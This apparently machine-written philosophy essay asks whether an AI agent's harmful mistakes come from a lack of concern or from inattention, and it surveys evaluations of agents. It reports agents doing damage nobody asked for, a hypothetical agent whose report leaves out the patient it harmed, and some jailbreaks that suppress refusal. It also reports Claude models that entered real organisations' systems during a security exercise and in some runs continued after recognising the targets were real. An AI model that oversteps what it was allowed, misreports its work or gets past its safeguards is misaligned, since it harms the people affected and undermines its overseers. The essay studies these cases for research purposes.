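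In *Neither pardon nor blame* (2021), Coren considers people who are clearly not morally responsible for an event, but who deserve reproach for it unless they have the right attitudes to it afterwards, such as regret. This would explain why we would be so hard on a driver who killed someone through inattention and then went cheerfully back to work. A defender of the quality-of-will view can accept much of this, because cheerfulness after such an accident is good evidence that the driver cares too little about other people. But the father is horrified by what he did, so he can't be blaming himself for his attitude afterwards.

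### How much of the dispute is about the word "blame"

Some of this disagreement is about which reactions to call "blame". Chislenko uses the word very broadly, for attention to something as a source of badness. Carol's roommates blame her in this sense if they focus on her forgetfulness as the source of the fire, even if they don't resent her. The father likewise blames himself when he can think of nothing but his own mistake. If we use the word this way, Björnsson and Clarke can both say that people rightly blame Carol. The same ambiguity limits the experiments, because a participant who says Randy's wife should blame him may mean only that she has a right to be annoyed.

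The participants also rated how guilty Randy should feel, which is harder to interpret as criticism of his skill. But people also say they feel guilty for skipping the gym, so the participants may not have had moral guilt in mind. Researchers could learn more by asking whether Randy's wife should resent him, whether he needs her forgiveness, and whether he could fairly object if she stayed angry after learning why he forgot.

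Many of the philosophers in this dispute could agree about much of what should happen after Ann's accident. She drove less attentively than she should have. She can't treat the death as something that merely happened near her, and she may owe the family an apology and whatever help she can give. The family can reasonably refuse to get into a car with her. All of this is true whether or not we call their reaction blame.

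But Clarke and the defenders of the quality-of-will view still disagree about when resentment is fitting. If it is fitting whenever someone has wronged us and could easily have avoided doing so, the family can fittingly resent Ann. If it is fitting only when someone has shown too little concern for us, they should stop resenting her once they know how much she cared, though they will still grieve and may still want her to make amends. Calling their reaction something other than resentment wouldn't resolve the disagreement, which is about whether they should keep having it.

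The same disagreement affects what a friend can honestly say to the father. If Clarke is right, the friend can tell him that he loved his daughter, that many good parents have made the same mistake and that he deserves mercy, but not that he has nothing to feel guilty about. If the quality-of-will view is right, the friend can also tell him he has nothing to feel guilty about. The father may not be able to believe it, but that wouldn't show it was false.

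## Can an AI system fail from lack of concern?

Nobody doubts that Colin could have cared about Joan, or that Ruth did, but it is much less clear that a computer program can care about anyone. Suppose a company that arranges home nursing uses an AI agent, a program built around a language model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself. An employee asks the agent to free up space on the company's servers. It opens a folder that nobody has changed for fourteen months, reads the first lines of the files and deletes the folder. One file held the only copy of a patient's dosing instructions, and the lines the agent read included the patient's name and the drug. The next nurse can't find the instructions, so the patient goes without the drug for two days. The agent's working notes and final report list the deleted folders and the space freed, but never mention the patient.

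People at the company might say that the system didn't care about the patient or wasn't paying attention. These are different explanations of what Colin and Ruth did, but when applied to the system, they may be two ways of saying that it deleted the wrong folder.

### What makes the two explanations different

"It didn't care" can explain an AI system's failure only if the system is the kind of thing that could have had a state that functions as concern. Such a state would make the patient's welfare count for its own sake in what the system does, across many tasks. A rule against deleting files with "patient" in their names isn't enough, because it wouldn't protect the same patient when the system plans the nurses' visits. If no AI system can have such a state, the file-cleaning system lacked concern only in the way a shredder does, and that lack doesn't explain its failure.

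"It wasn't paying attention" is a different explanation only if the system also has abilities that can fail while that state is intact, as Ruth's attention did. Suppose the system would have stopped if the dosing instructions had been in one of ten files. But they were in one of forty thousand, and by the time it chose which folders to delete, the line about the drug no longer affected its output. That could be a mere lapse. If its tools had shown it only the file names, it would have had no evidence of the danger, like Rosa with the poisoned sugar, and so would not have lapsed.

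A simple spam filter meets neither requirement. It adds up points for suspicious words and blocks any message that scores too high. If it blocks an email from a hospital, we could say it cares too little about hospitals or is bad at recognising them. But changing the points would correct either fault equally well, so the two faults are not really different.

Some AI systems seem to have more structure than this. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and a training procedure makes it more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada distinguishes the reward function, which determines what counts as success, from the system's learned predictions of how much reward each action will bring. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes may still end up with grapes, because it doesn't know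 which action leads to cheese or because it makes a mistake. An agent whose reward function favours patients' safety could likewise delete a patient's file because of a bad prediction. Its failure would be like Ruth's, but if its reward function gave patients no weight, its failure would be like Colin's.

We cannot always tell the two explanations apart this way, because the reward function is often part of the software that trained the system rather than part of the system that deletes the files.

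### Whether training by reward produces desires

Arpaly and Schroeder identify intrinsic desires with states of a reward system. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte 2024) argues that, on this theory, AI systems can have intrinsic desires. In the paper's example, Louis makes the right step in a dance and his partner smiles. Seeing the smile triggers a learning signal that makes him more likely to repeat the step. Because smiles have this effect on him, he wants people to smile at him. Altehenger and colleagues think a game-playing program that learns from a human player's positive feedback wants that feedback in the same sense.

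But Louis sees the smile, and his own brain produces the learning signal. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin describes a simple kind of training in which the training procedure adjusts the network's connections according to the reward after the network has produced its output, so the reward has no effect on how the network processes that input. He notes that some other systems can use past rewards to choose later actions. Butlin is asking whether AI systems have experiences that feel good or bad, but the simple case also raises a problem for the reward theory of desire. If the training software registers that the system has freed some space and sends the signal, then the software, rather than the system, represents the reward. The system would have a desire only if we counted the training software as part of it, just as the dopamine system is part of Louis.

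Even then, the system might want the wrong thing. Suppose the developers reward it whenever a reviewer rates a clean-up as safe. On the reward theory, it might come to want good ratings, and a reviewer who doesn't know that the dosing instructions existed will give a good rating even if the clean-up deleted them. The system would then be like the niece who visits her sick uncle to get a Christmas present. To have moral concern, it would have to want the patient to be well for the patient's sake.

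Butlin disagrees more generally with the theory. In the abstract of "Why Hunger is not a Desire", he claims that his own account has an advantage over Schroeder's because it sharply distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food. If he is right, training by reward might give a system something closer to hunger than to concern.

### What remains when the system stops learning

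Developers commonly finish training a model before they release it, and using it afterwards doesn't change its connections. If this is true of the file-cleaning system, nothing in it produces learning signals any more. On a strict reading of the reward theory, it therefore lost all its desires when training ended, though it behaves exactly as it did just before.

That is hard to accept as an account of caring. Suppose an injury left Ruth unable to learn from rewards but otherwise unchanged. She would still ring Joan, worry about her and usually notice when she was unhappy, and most people would say that Ruth still cared about Joan. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Ruth's reward system is still in the right state, even though she no longer learns from its signals. But that reply doesn't apply to the file-cleaning system, which no longer has a reward system. Arpaly and Schroeder must either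 accept that such systems have no desires once training is over or amend the theory so that a desire can be a lasting result of past learning.

The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares one kind of reinforcement learning system to an agent with desires, together with a little demon that manipulates them. When training ends, the demon leaves, but the desires can stay, a picture that fits the amended theory. Butlin gives a real example of an evaluation that doesn't depend on further learning. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a value network that evaluates possible future positions. These evaluations affect which moves it makes during play, when it receives no reward signals.

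Two of the other theories of desire that Altehenger and colleagues discuss would let a system keep its desires after training. On a simple functionalist theory, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On a teleofunctionalist theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, and either learning or a designer's intentions can give it that function. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also suggests that the history of an activity can explain why it has a purpose. On the remaining theory, desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. Altehenger and colleagues think this theory leaves the matter open, because nobody has settled which physical or functional properties are enough for feelings.

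So the case for desires in trained systems is better on some rival theories than on the reward theory, which is awkward for anyone who wants to extend Arpaly and Schroeder's account to AI. It can also be hard to tell what a trained system's evaluations represent. AlphaGo aims only to win, so if it rates a losing position highly, it has made a mistake about how to win. But if the file-cleaning system gives a low value to checking a folder for medical records, it may have learned to give patients little weight, or it may give them great weight but underestimate how much checking would protect them. Without the original reward function, we would need some other way to separate what the system aims at from what it predicts.

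### Goals that someone writes down

The file-cleaning system is a language agent, a language model connected to software that gives it a memory, a way to act and often a list of goals. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, compares two views of such systems. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents plausibly have beliefs and desires according to the leading theories of mind. Their main example is a simulated town with 25 characters. When the designers gave one character the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, it invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event.

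They don't attribute a mind to everything that behaves as if it had one. A marionette has no desires, because the puppeteer's beliefs about how it will move explain each of its movements. The file-cleaning system seems to pass this test, since neither the employee nor the developers had any beliefs about what it would do with that folder.

Butlin agrees that the characters in the town are agents, because they can learn which outputs help to achieve their goals, but he doesn't think having a goal is enough to have a desire. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who has a state that makes him turn on radios although he sees nothing good in doing so. Butlin thinks a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make a person's desires fit together. People drop or revise desires that conflict with others, for example, and their activities change what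 they want. The characters can reflect on their memories, but their goals don't change in this way because the designers fix them.

Suppose the employee had added a sentence to the system's instructions telling it to protect anyone who depends on the files. The system might then have looked for such people before deleting anything, so the sentence would have had some of the same effects as concern. But another employee could remove the sentence the next day, and the system would go back to looking only for space. Ruth's concern for Joan, by contrast, has grown out of their friendship, and losing it would change much else about her. Butlin's requirements help explain why it seems wrong to say that the sentence makes the system care.

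They may still be stricter than we need to tell two kinds of failure apart. A system that has the sentence but overlooks one line among forty thousand files fails differently from a system that has no goal of protecting anyone. A functional substitute for concern is enough for that distinction, whether or not it counts as a desire. But if it isn't a desire, "it didn't care" means less when said of the system than when said of Colin, and we can't assume that the same moral conclusions follow.

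### From lacking concern to missing the patient

Altehenger and colleagues apply the quality-of-will view to Tesber, an imaginary self-driving taxi whose main goal is to maximise profit. In a dark, narrow lane, Tesber detects a man lying on the ground. It calculates that running him over is the quickest way to continue and that nobody will find out, and it does so. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is blameworthy in a limited sense, as a human driver with the same priorities would be, because its lack of a desire to avoid killing people explains what it did.

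Like Gunnemyr and Touborg, they hold that an absence can explain an event only if what was missing was a realistic possibility. The designers could easily have given Tesber a desire to avoid killing people, and it would then have stopped or turned round.

But Tesber had detected the man, whereas the file-cleaning system, as far as its notes show, never recognized that anyone would be harmed. Its goal of freeing space gives it a reason to delete the folder but no reason to miss what the dosing instructions meant. Likewise, Colin's failure to notice Joan's distress served none of his aims. In both cases, lack of concern has to explain the failure to notice. We can adapt Ingram's comparison person and imagine a system with the same abilities, tools and instructions, but with adequate concern for patients. If that system would have picked out the drug's name and checked, lack of concern probably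 explains why the actual one didn't. If it would have missed the line too, the failure looks like a mere lapse, or like something no system of that kind could have avoided.

Altehenger and colleagues think their condition may excuse dogs and toddlers, who have no realistic way to acquire a desire to avoid killing people. Suppose that two companies independently release identical AI systems, and each system deletes a patient's file. One company could have added a concern for patients with an afternoon's extra training, while the other had no way to add it. On this condition, lack of concern might explain only the deletion by the first company's system. That is a strange result, because the systems are identical and the difference seems to be in what the companies could have done.

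### Malfunction, indifference and incompetence

Some philosophers deny that AI systems have any will of their own. The best-known argument is John Searle's Chinese room, which is meant to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Altehenger and colleagues find it unconvincing, but it is one of several general arguments against the idea that AI systems have states such as beliefs and desires.

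*Desire homuncularism*, an abstract about what it takes to care, argues that a genuine mind's goals come from its parts, which don't merely serve those goals. A volunteer club works this way, because its aims come from what its members want and change when it gains or loses members. A corporation, however, still aims to maximise profit when it replaces an employee. The file-cleaning system seems closer to the corporation, since replacing its memory or search tool would leave its goal of freeing space unchanged.

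Even if AI systems have no will, not every failure is a malfunction. If developers built the system only to free up space, it worked as designed when it deleted the folder, and the design was at fault. If they built it to protect patients and it lost track of the dosing instructions, it malfunctioned. The two systems need different repairs, so even a sceptic about AI minds needs a distinction rather like the one between Colin and Ruth, though she can still deny that the systems differ morally.

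At the other extreme, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King argue that some decision-making algorithms can show too little regard for certain groups, and that resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses. They go further than Altehenger and colleagues, who defend only evaluating the system negatively and disapproving of what it did.

*Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* takes an intermediate position, on which a system that breaks a norm is at least prima facie blameworthy if it was committed to that norm, and otherwise incompetent but not morally accountable. Being committed to a norm takes more than a tendency to follow it. According to the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, it requires at least being prepared to criticise oneself or accept criticism for breaking the norm. The file-cleaning system could then be criticised for doing its job badly, but not morally blamed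 unless it was committed to protecting patients.

This conflicts with the quality-of-will view. For Arpaly, a lack of concern for others makes a person blameworthy, but here a lack of commitment to a norm protects a system from blame. If the same rule applied to people, someone who had never accepted any demand to consider others would escape moral blame for ignoring them. A defender could answer that ordinary adults nearly always accept some such demand. Colin would probably be embarrassed if Joan told him how he had behaved, and that might be enough to make him accountable.

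### Blaming the people behind the system

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots can't be morally responsible, because other agents design and build them to have a certain character. They think a robot is in this respect like a person manipulated into having certain goals. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a man can be ruthless even if he had no control over becoming so. That is a good reply if blaming the system only involves calling it ruthless. Whether the reply also justifies resenting the system depends on whether resentment requires control, which Arpaly denies.

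Sripada reaches a similar conclusion about systems that learn from rewards. Learning can make an agent better at obtaining reward but can't correct its reward function, because that function defines what counts as improvement. Adding a higher-level function that chooses among reward functions doesn't solve this, since someone must specify that function too. So an agent with a bad reward function can't knowingly and competently choose to do good, and Sripada concludes that it can't be truly morally responsible for the bad things it does.

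Sripada thinks it is plausible that human beings, like the system, are reinforcement learning agents. If we are, his conclusion applies equally to us, and Colin would escape blame as well. The argument therefore gives no reason to treat the system and Colin differently unless people learn what matters to them in some other way.

If the system isn't to blame, the people who built or used it may be. Perhaps the employee let it delete files without keeping a backup, or the developers never tested it on medical records. Their failures raise the same question as Colin's and Ruth's. A developer may have skipped a test because she didn't care about patients, or forgotten it even though she cared a great deal. If she skipped it knowing it was essential, tracing can connect her choice to what happened to the patient. But sometimes nobody has enough knowledge or control to be responsible for what an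 autonomous system does, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

The opposite danger is that people blame whoever is nearest. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the excessive responsibility that can fall on a human operator when an automated system fails. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some of it to the AI system and when they can't. In the file-deletion case, the employee who typed the request is the obvious person to receive the system's share of the blame, even if the developers had far more power to prevent the harm.

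### What Sher's and Clarke's conditions would imply

Sher and Clarke developed their conditions for people, so we can only infer what those conditions imply about the file-cleaning system. Sher's condition about unawareness doesn't require a lack of concern. The system had evidence about the patient, and its trained dispositions presumably explain why it failed to recognise what that evidence meant. If it could have recognised this and needed to do so to meet an obligation, its failure fell below a standard. The system might then satisfy Sher's condition even if it was trying to protect patients.

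But Sher's condition applies only to agents who already meet the other requirements for responsibility, and the traits he has in mind help make someone a responsible agent. A program may have stable dispositions without being a responsible agent, so having them doesn't show that the failure is the program's own in Sher's sense.

On Clarke's view, blame requires more than an unused ability. He blames Ann partly because her inattention is irrational given what she values, and he doesn't blame the careful person who drops a vase. Suppose the system aims to protect patients and nearly always checks for medical records, but fails to check this time. Its failure would resemble the executive failures Clarke describes. If the system has no such aim, the deletion isn't a failure to carry out an aim, and the only possible ground for blame would be indifference. So a capacity view of this kind doesn't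 avoid the question of whether the system has anything like a will.

Clarke also says that Ann wronged the passenger because he had a claim on her. The patient surely has a claim on the nursing company to keep the instructions safe. It is less obvious that the patient has a separate claim on the software, even if the software has every ability needed to do so.

### Lacking concern without deserving resentment

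An AI system could fail from lack of concern and still not be a fitting target of blame. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) assume that many AI systems are agents in a minimal sense, with states that represent the world, states that motivate them, and the capacity to act on both. They point out that toddlers and many animals are also agents in this sense, and that it is at least an open question whether such agents can be blameworthy.

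Altehenger and Menges also distinguish whether it makes sense to blame AI systems from whether AI systems can be blameworthy. They argue that we have some reason to blame AI systems because doing so lets us protest against what happened, show our commitment to certain values and start conversations about them. Blame can't make current systems suffer in the way believers in retribution think wrongdoers deserve, since these systems plausibly have no conscious experiences. But the patient's family could still protest that nobody should treat medical files as clutter, and the company might listen. As with Schlick's view of responsibility, though, good effects don't make blame fitting.

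*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) cites an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which a human being, a corporation or a robot decides to use a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Participants gave the robot some blame, though less than the human or the corporation. So people are ready to blame robots, but they could be wrong to do so. *Who is responsible?* (2025), on blame for robots' errors, cites Kate Manne's point that reactive attitudes often follow differences in power and keep vulnerable groups in line. If people's reactions to one another can depart from morality in this way, their reactions to robots can too.

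The obvious response to the file-cleaning system is to retrain it, which fits what Strawson calls the objective attitude and suggests why resentment may be out of place. The patient may also see no point in demanding regard from the system, and may instead demand it from the company that chose to use the system.

Guilt is a further difficulty, because being blameworthy includes being a fitting target of one's own guilt, and it is uncertain whether any AI system can feel anything. Still, being unable to feel guilt doesn't obviously protect a human being from resentment. Many people would resent a psychopath who hurt them for fun, even if they believed he would never feel guilty. They might say that he at least understands what he did to them. The file-cleaning system might be unable to understand what it did to the patient, even if it produced a perfect apology.

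## How to tell why an AI system missed a harm

Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, sometimes do damage much like the file-cleaning system's. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave four of these agents 150 harmless-sounding tasks. One task was to add the contents of one file to another, using a script that wouldn't add them again if run twice. One agent did this by emptying the file it had copied from, which the user had never asked it to change. The four agents, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the damage the tests checked for.

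Chen and colleagues chose tasks on which weaker agents had already caused damage, so agents probably cause it less often in ordinary use. The tests also inspect only the files an agent leaves behind, so they can't show why it caused the damage. The agent that emptied the file may not have noticed that the user might want it. It may have noticed this but given it no weight, or treated it as a reason not to empty the file and gone ahead anyway. Or it may have wrongly assumed the user had no further use for the file.

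### Four explanations and the evidence for each

Any of these could also explain why the file-cleaning system deleted the only copy of a patient's dosing instructions. A system represents a harm if it has an internal state that stands for that harm, such as one that tracks whether deleting a file would leave someone without a drug. The system may have had no such state, or it may have had one that didn't affect which folders it chose. The state may have counted against deleting the folder but been outweighed by the goal of freeing space. Or a false belief, such as that the company kept backups, may have made the deletion look safe.

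| Failure | Behaviour to expect | Reasoning text to expect | Internal measurements to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm not represented | Deletes the folder, and may miss the harm even when someone asks about it | No mention of the patient | No state that tracks the danger |
| Represented but not used | Deletes the folder, but stops when someone draws attention to the harm | No mention, or a mention that changes nothing in the plan | A state tracks the danger but has little effect on the choice |
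| Weighed and overridden | Deletes the folder even after identifying the harm, but stops if the harm is bad enough | Mentions the patient and gives a reason to go ahead | A state tracks the danger and pushes against deletion, but other states outweigh it |
| Hidden by a false belief | Stops on learning that there is no backup | Says or assumes that there is a backup | A state stands for the backup, and the danger registers once that state changes |

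Finding out where the process failed doesn't settle whether the system is more like Ruth or Colin. It may have failed to represent the harm because it couldn't keep track of forty thousand files, or because it gave patients' interests no weight. Overriding a harm looks most like a lack of concern, as with Arpaly's Mary, who knew her friend would be upset and still didn't post the book. But a system might override the harm to one patient because the servers were about to fail, which would cut off access to every other patient's records.

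### What reasoning text leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this doesn't always show which of the four explanations is right, because what a model writes about a danger may not match how it acts. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes trials in which a planted piece of code runs if an agent loads the wrong program module. In 28 trials, agents showed some signs of awareness of a risk without explicitly recognising how the trap worked, and in 27 of those trials they ran the planted code. In 8 other trials, agents expressed no awareness of any risk and never ran it. Six of these were runs of GPT-6 Astra, which consistently started its programs from outside the folder containing the planted code. That might have been a precaution it didn't mention, or just its usual way of working.

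A model's silence about a harm is poor evidence that it didn't represent the harm. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test of agents that use risky third-party add-ons, includes a category for agents that finish the task safely without warning anyone. But it classes an agent as "unaware" if it takes the risky path and shows no explicit sign of recognising the risk. Some of those agents may have represented the risk without using that information.

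The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with its choice. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested whether four leading models look for evidence of a danger before acting, and found that their stated reasons didn't reliably reveal which factors governed the decision. Asking a model about its conduct afterwards can be unreliable too. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents' answers about who was responsible for a joint decision were largely unrelated to how far they had compromised.

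Researchers can test whether a sentence in the reasoning affects what the system does by changing that sentence. If the file-cleaning system writes that a patient may need the folder but that space is short, they can remove the remark about space and let the system continue. If it still deletes the folder, the lack of space probably wasn't the reason, even though the system cited it.

### Looking for the harm inside the model

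A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with three fairly small open models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They averaged the numbers a model produced for harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as a "direction" that represents harmfulness. They found it most clearly at the end of the user's request. A different direction, for refusal, appeared slightly later, after the formatting that follows the request.

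To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, they gave the model harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked whether each could cause harm. The model tended to answer yes when they added the harmfulness direction to its internal activations, but still tended to answer no when they added the refusal direction. They also found that some tricks for getting a model to help with a harmful request weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place, so the model represents the harm without using it to refuse.

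In these experiments, though, the request itself was harmful. The employee who asked for more space made a harmless request, and the danger to the patient was a side effect that the system had to discover. Researchers could collect pairs of folders that differ only in whether anyone still depends on the contents, and look for a direction that separates them. They would need to include medical files that nobody uses any more, or they might find only a direction for medical words. If the direction appeared when the system read the line about the drug, they could strengthen it and see whether the system then kept the folder. If they found no direction, the system might still have represented the danger in a way their method couldn't detect.

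### Asking about the harm directly

Researchers can learn much about why a system missed a harm without looking inside the model. They can run the system once as usual, then run it again, asking whether deleting the folder could hurt anyone before letting it continue the task. If it still can't identify the harm, it probably lacks the knowledge or the evidence. If it identifies the harm and deletes the folder anyway, it is more likely that it overrode the concern in the first run. If it identifies the harm and stops, it had an ability it didn't use the first time.

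Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*. They wrote 416 scenarios in which a person is heading for an accident, and presented them as pictures or written logs. They told 36 models to act as reminder assistants, without asking about any particular danger, and ran each model 16 times on each scenario it could handle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, found the danger in 71% of its attempts with pictures and 64% with text. It found the danger in all 16 attempts for only 55% of the picture scenarios and 45% of the text ones.

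Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. When Yuan and colleagues tested several models on the relevant safety facts with true-or-false questions, the models got more than 80% right. The researchers also went back to two models' failed attempts, supplied the safety rule and asked whether anything in the scenario broke it. The models then found the problem in 68% to 93% of cases. But the rule told them part of what to look for, as if someone had told Ruth that people who are upset often leave their food, and then asked her to look at Joan's plate.

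For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans, each mentioning both a small growth in the lung and an unrelated emergency, such as air trapped around a lung. When asked for all the significant findings, four models reported the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the growth, GPT-4o reported the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The descriptions were the same for both requests, so the models were able to report the emergency but often didn't.

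Shin compares this to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. But he measured only what the models reported. A model might have represented the emergency and left it out because the user had asked about something else, which would be closer to overriding than to inattention. With a single narrow question about the growth added, the models gave the shortest answers and reported the emergency least often. This suggests some models may have been restricting what they wrote about, though it doesn't show what they had represented.

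The same gap appears with other kinds of material. *From Sports to Safety* (2026) tests models on videos of accidents. Doubao-seed-1.8 predicted 88% of the hazards in one set from the earliest part of the video when the question mentioned danger, but only 59% when it didn't. Open models fell below 9%. *Before You Continue* (2026) describes a test, TriggerBench, in which models often recall a fact that should restrict what they do but fail to act on it.

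### Why a good answer doesn't prove concern

If a waiter had asked Colin or Ruth whether Joan seemed all right, either could have looked at her and said no. The question would have directed their attention to what a concerned and undistracted friend would have noticed unasked, so their answers would not have shown how they differed. People who care about something tend to notice it without a prompt, and a system that identifies a harm only when asked has not shown that it notices harms unprompted.

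A good answer doesn't show that the system represented the harm the first time. It may have worked out what the line about the drug meant only when asked. If it now keeps the folder, it may be treating the question as a hint that the user wants it to stop. Researchers should therefore also ask it other questions, such as how large the folder is, and ask about folders that nobody needs. A system that says every deletion might hurt someone would pass the first test without recognising the harm. In a related experiment with chest images, Shin asked models to describe anything unexpected, and GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of the images that contained none.

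Noticing a harm unasked is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the emergency in 96% of a smaller set of 24 scans, even when told to mention nothing except the growth. This could be a sign of something that functions as concern for the patient, or it could come from a narrow habit of reporting medical emergencies, which would do nothing for a patient whose records were in the wrong folder. To find out which, we would have to test whether the model also protects people in tasks very different from reading scans.

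Concern should also affect what a system looks for. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* reports that the models that checked for danger most often weren't necessarily the ones that stopped most often once they found it. A test that puts the danger in front of a model can measure only whether it stops. Some harms are hard to find because they depend on what somebody hasn't done. In *PASTABench* (2026), these were the hardest category for every model, and GPT-4o reached a "Good Rate" of only 23.3%. In the file-cleaning case, the danger likewise arose because nobody had made a second copy.

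### Varying distraction and whose interests are at stake

To find out whether a failure was more like Ruth's or Colin's, researchers can vary how distracting the task is and, separately, whose interests are at stake. Distraction is easier to study. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models to list the morally relevant features of short stories, and had people compare the answers with those of members of the public. With 12 stories from earlier research, four models did better than the public and none did worse. With 12 new stories that surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant detail, three did worse and none did better.

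The irrelevant detail may not be the reason, because the new stories differed in other ways. For example, the old ones might have been in the models' training data. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a later study by most of the same researchers, kept the moral content fixed and changed only the distraction. It tested eight newer models on 1,000 cases, with and without additions such as an unrelated story or an old conversation. The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but had little effect on their content. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same content, lists made with and without the distraction averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases.

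This is more encouraging, but Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gave the same vague list for every version would also score well. In both studies, the researchers asked the models for moral features, so the results show how well distracted models answer a moral question, but not whether they would think of one on their own while clearing out a server.

Gail defends Amina by pointing out that she forgot emails about her own tenure case as well as Ophelia's. A similar test for an AI system changes whose interests are at stake. The system may have no interests of its own, but the test can use the success of its task instead. Suppose researchers plant one line in a folder, showing either that a patient's treatment depends on the folder or that the clean-up program itself does. The folder holds either ten files or forty thousand, and the researchers run each version 100 times.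 The table gives invented results for four systems. The middle columns show how often each system deleted the folder. The last column shows how often it identified the danger to the patient when asked, in another 100 runs with the large folder. Suppose that all four nearly always identify the danger to the program when asked.

| Invented system | 10 files, patient | 10 files, program | 40,000 files, patient | 40,000 files, program | Identifies danger to patient when asked |
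|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 3 | 40 | 38 | 97 |
| B | 62 | 2 | 66 | 8 | 96 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 41 | 9 | 97 |
| D | 94 | 2 | 95 | 9 | 11 |

System A fails much more often in the large folder, and about equally often whichever danger the line describes, which is what we would expect from mere lapses. System B usually deletes the patient's folder even when there are only ten files, but hardly ever deletes the folder its own program needs. Its failures look like indifference, since distraction can't explain this pattern and B can understand the line well enough to identify the danger when asked. System D may simply not know what the line about the patient means. The last column distinguishes D from the others, but not A from B.

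System C resembles John, who pockets a colleague's pen only because he is distracted. It protects the patient when it has little else to deal with. In a large folder, it still usually notices a threat to its program but often misses the threat to the patient. Its attention seems to go first to whatever affects the task, so it gives patients some weight, but perhaps not enough. Alternatively, training may have given C far more practice at spotting obstacles to its task. Practice can have this effect without concern, as when the retired gamekeeper still notices birds he no longer cares about. Researchers could give C the same amount of practice at spotting lines about patients, without rewarding it for protecting them, and see whether it still misses threats to patients more often than threats to its program.

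The counts also have a margin of error. Results of 40 and 38 are compatible with a real difference of more than 10 points in either direction, so 100 runs can't show that system A treats the two dangers exactly alike. The gap between 41 and 9 for system C is too large to plausibly be chance. But all these runs use one folder, and a fair test would need many folders.

How consistently a system fails may not be enough to tell a lapse from indifference. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part, usually by giving the model the same question at least 30 times. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions and coding, the inconsistent share of errors grew as the models spent longer reasoning or acting. A single deletion during a long clean-up is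 therefore weak evidence of how the system usually behaves.

But inconsistency doesn't tell us whether a failure was a lapse. Suppose deleting the folder counts as an error of 1 and keeping it as 0, and a system deletes it in a fraction *p* of its runs. Its average squared error is *p*, of which *p*² is consistent and *p*(1 − *p*) is inconsistent, so the inconsistent share is 1 − *p*. With the patient's line among forty thousand files, that share is 0.60 for system A and 0.59 for system C, although only C treats the patient and the program differently. For a single yes-or-no choice, the share gives no information beyond the failure rate. It is more informative when there are several ways to go wrong, because a system may give the same wrong answer every time or a different one each time.

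### Models that took real organisations for part of an exercise

In a real case, it can be hard to separate a false belief from the other explanations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests with it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that, across six of them, models had entered the systems of three real organisations.

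At first, all three models involved treated these organisations as part of the exercise. They had good reason to, since their instructions said so and such exercises often look realistic. They differed in what they did when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the runs. In each of them, it eventually wrote that the system was real, and it carried on.
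- Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It never reconsidered, and treated later signs of outside activity as scripted.
- An internal research model assumed for most of its run that its targets were simulated. After getting into one organisation's system, it concluded that the organisation was real and stopped.

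A false belief explains the research model's conduct well, because the conduct changed when the belief did, but it doesn't fully explain what Opus 4.7 did. In two of its runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, so it may have replaced one false belief with another. Anthropic later explains all the runs in which a model recognised a real system and continued this way, but in describing the incidents it mentions such reasoning in only two of the four. In the other two, Opus 4.7 may have recognised the harm and gone ahead anyway, or recognised that the company was real without this affecting its plan.

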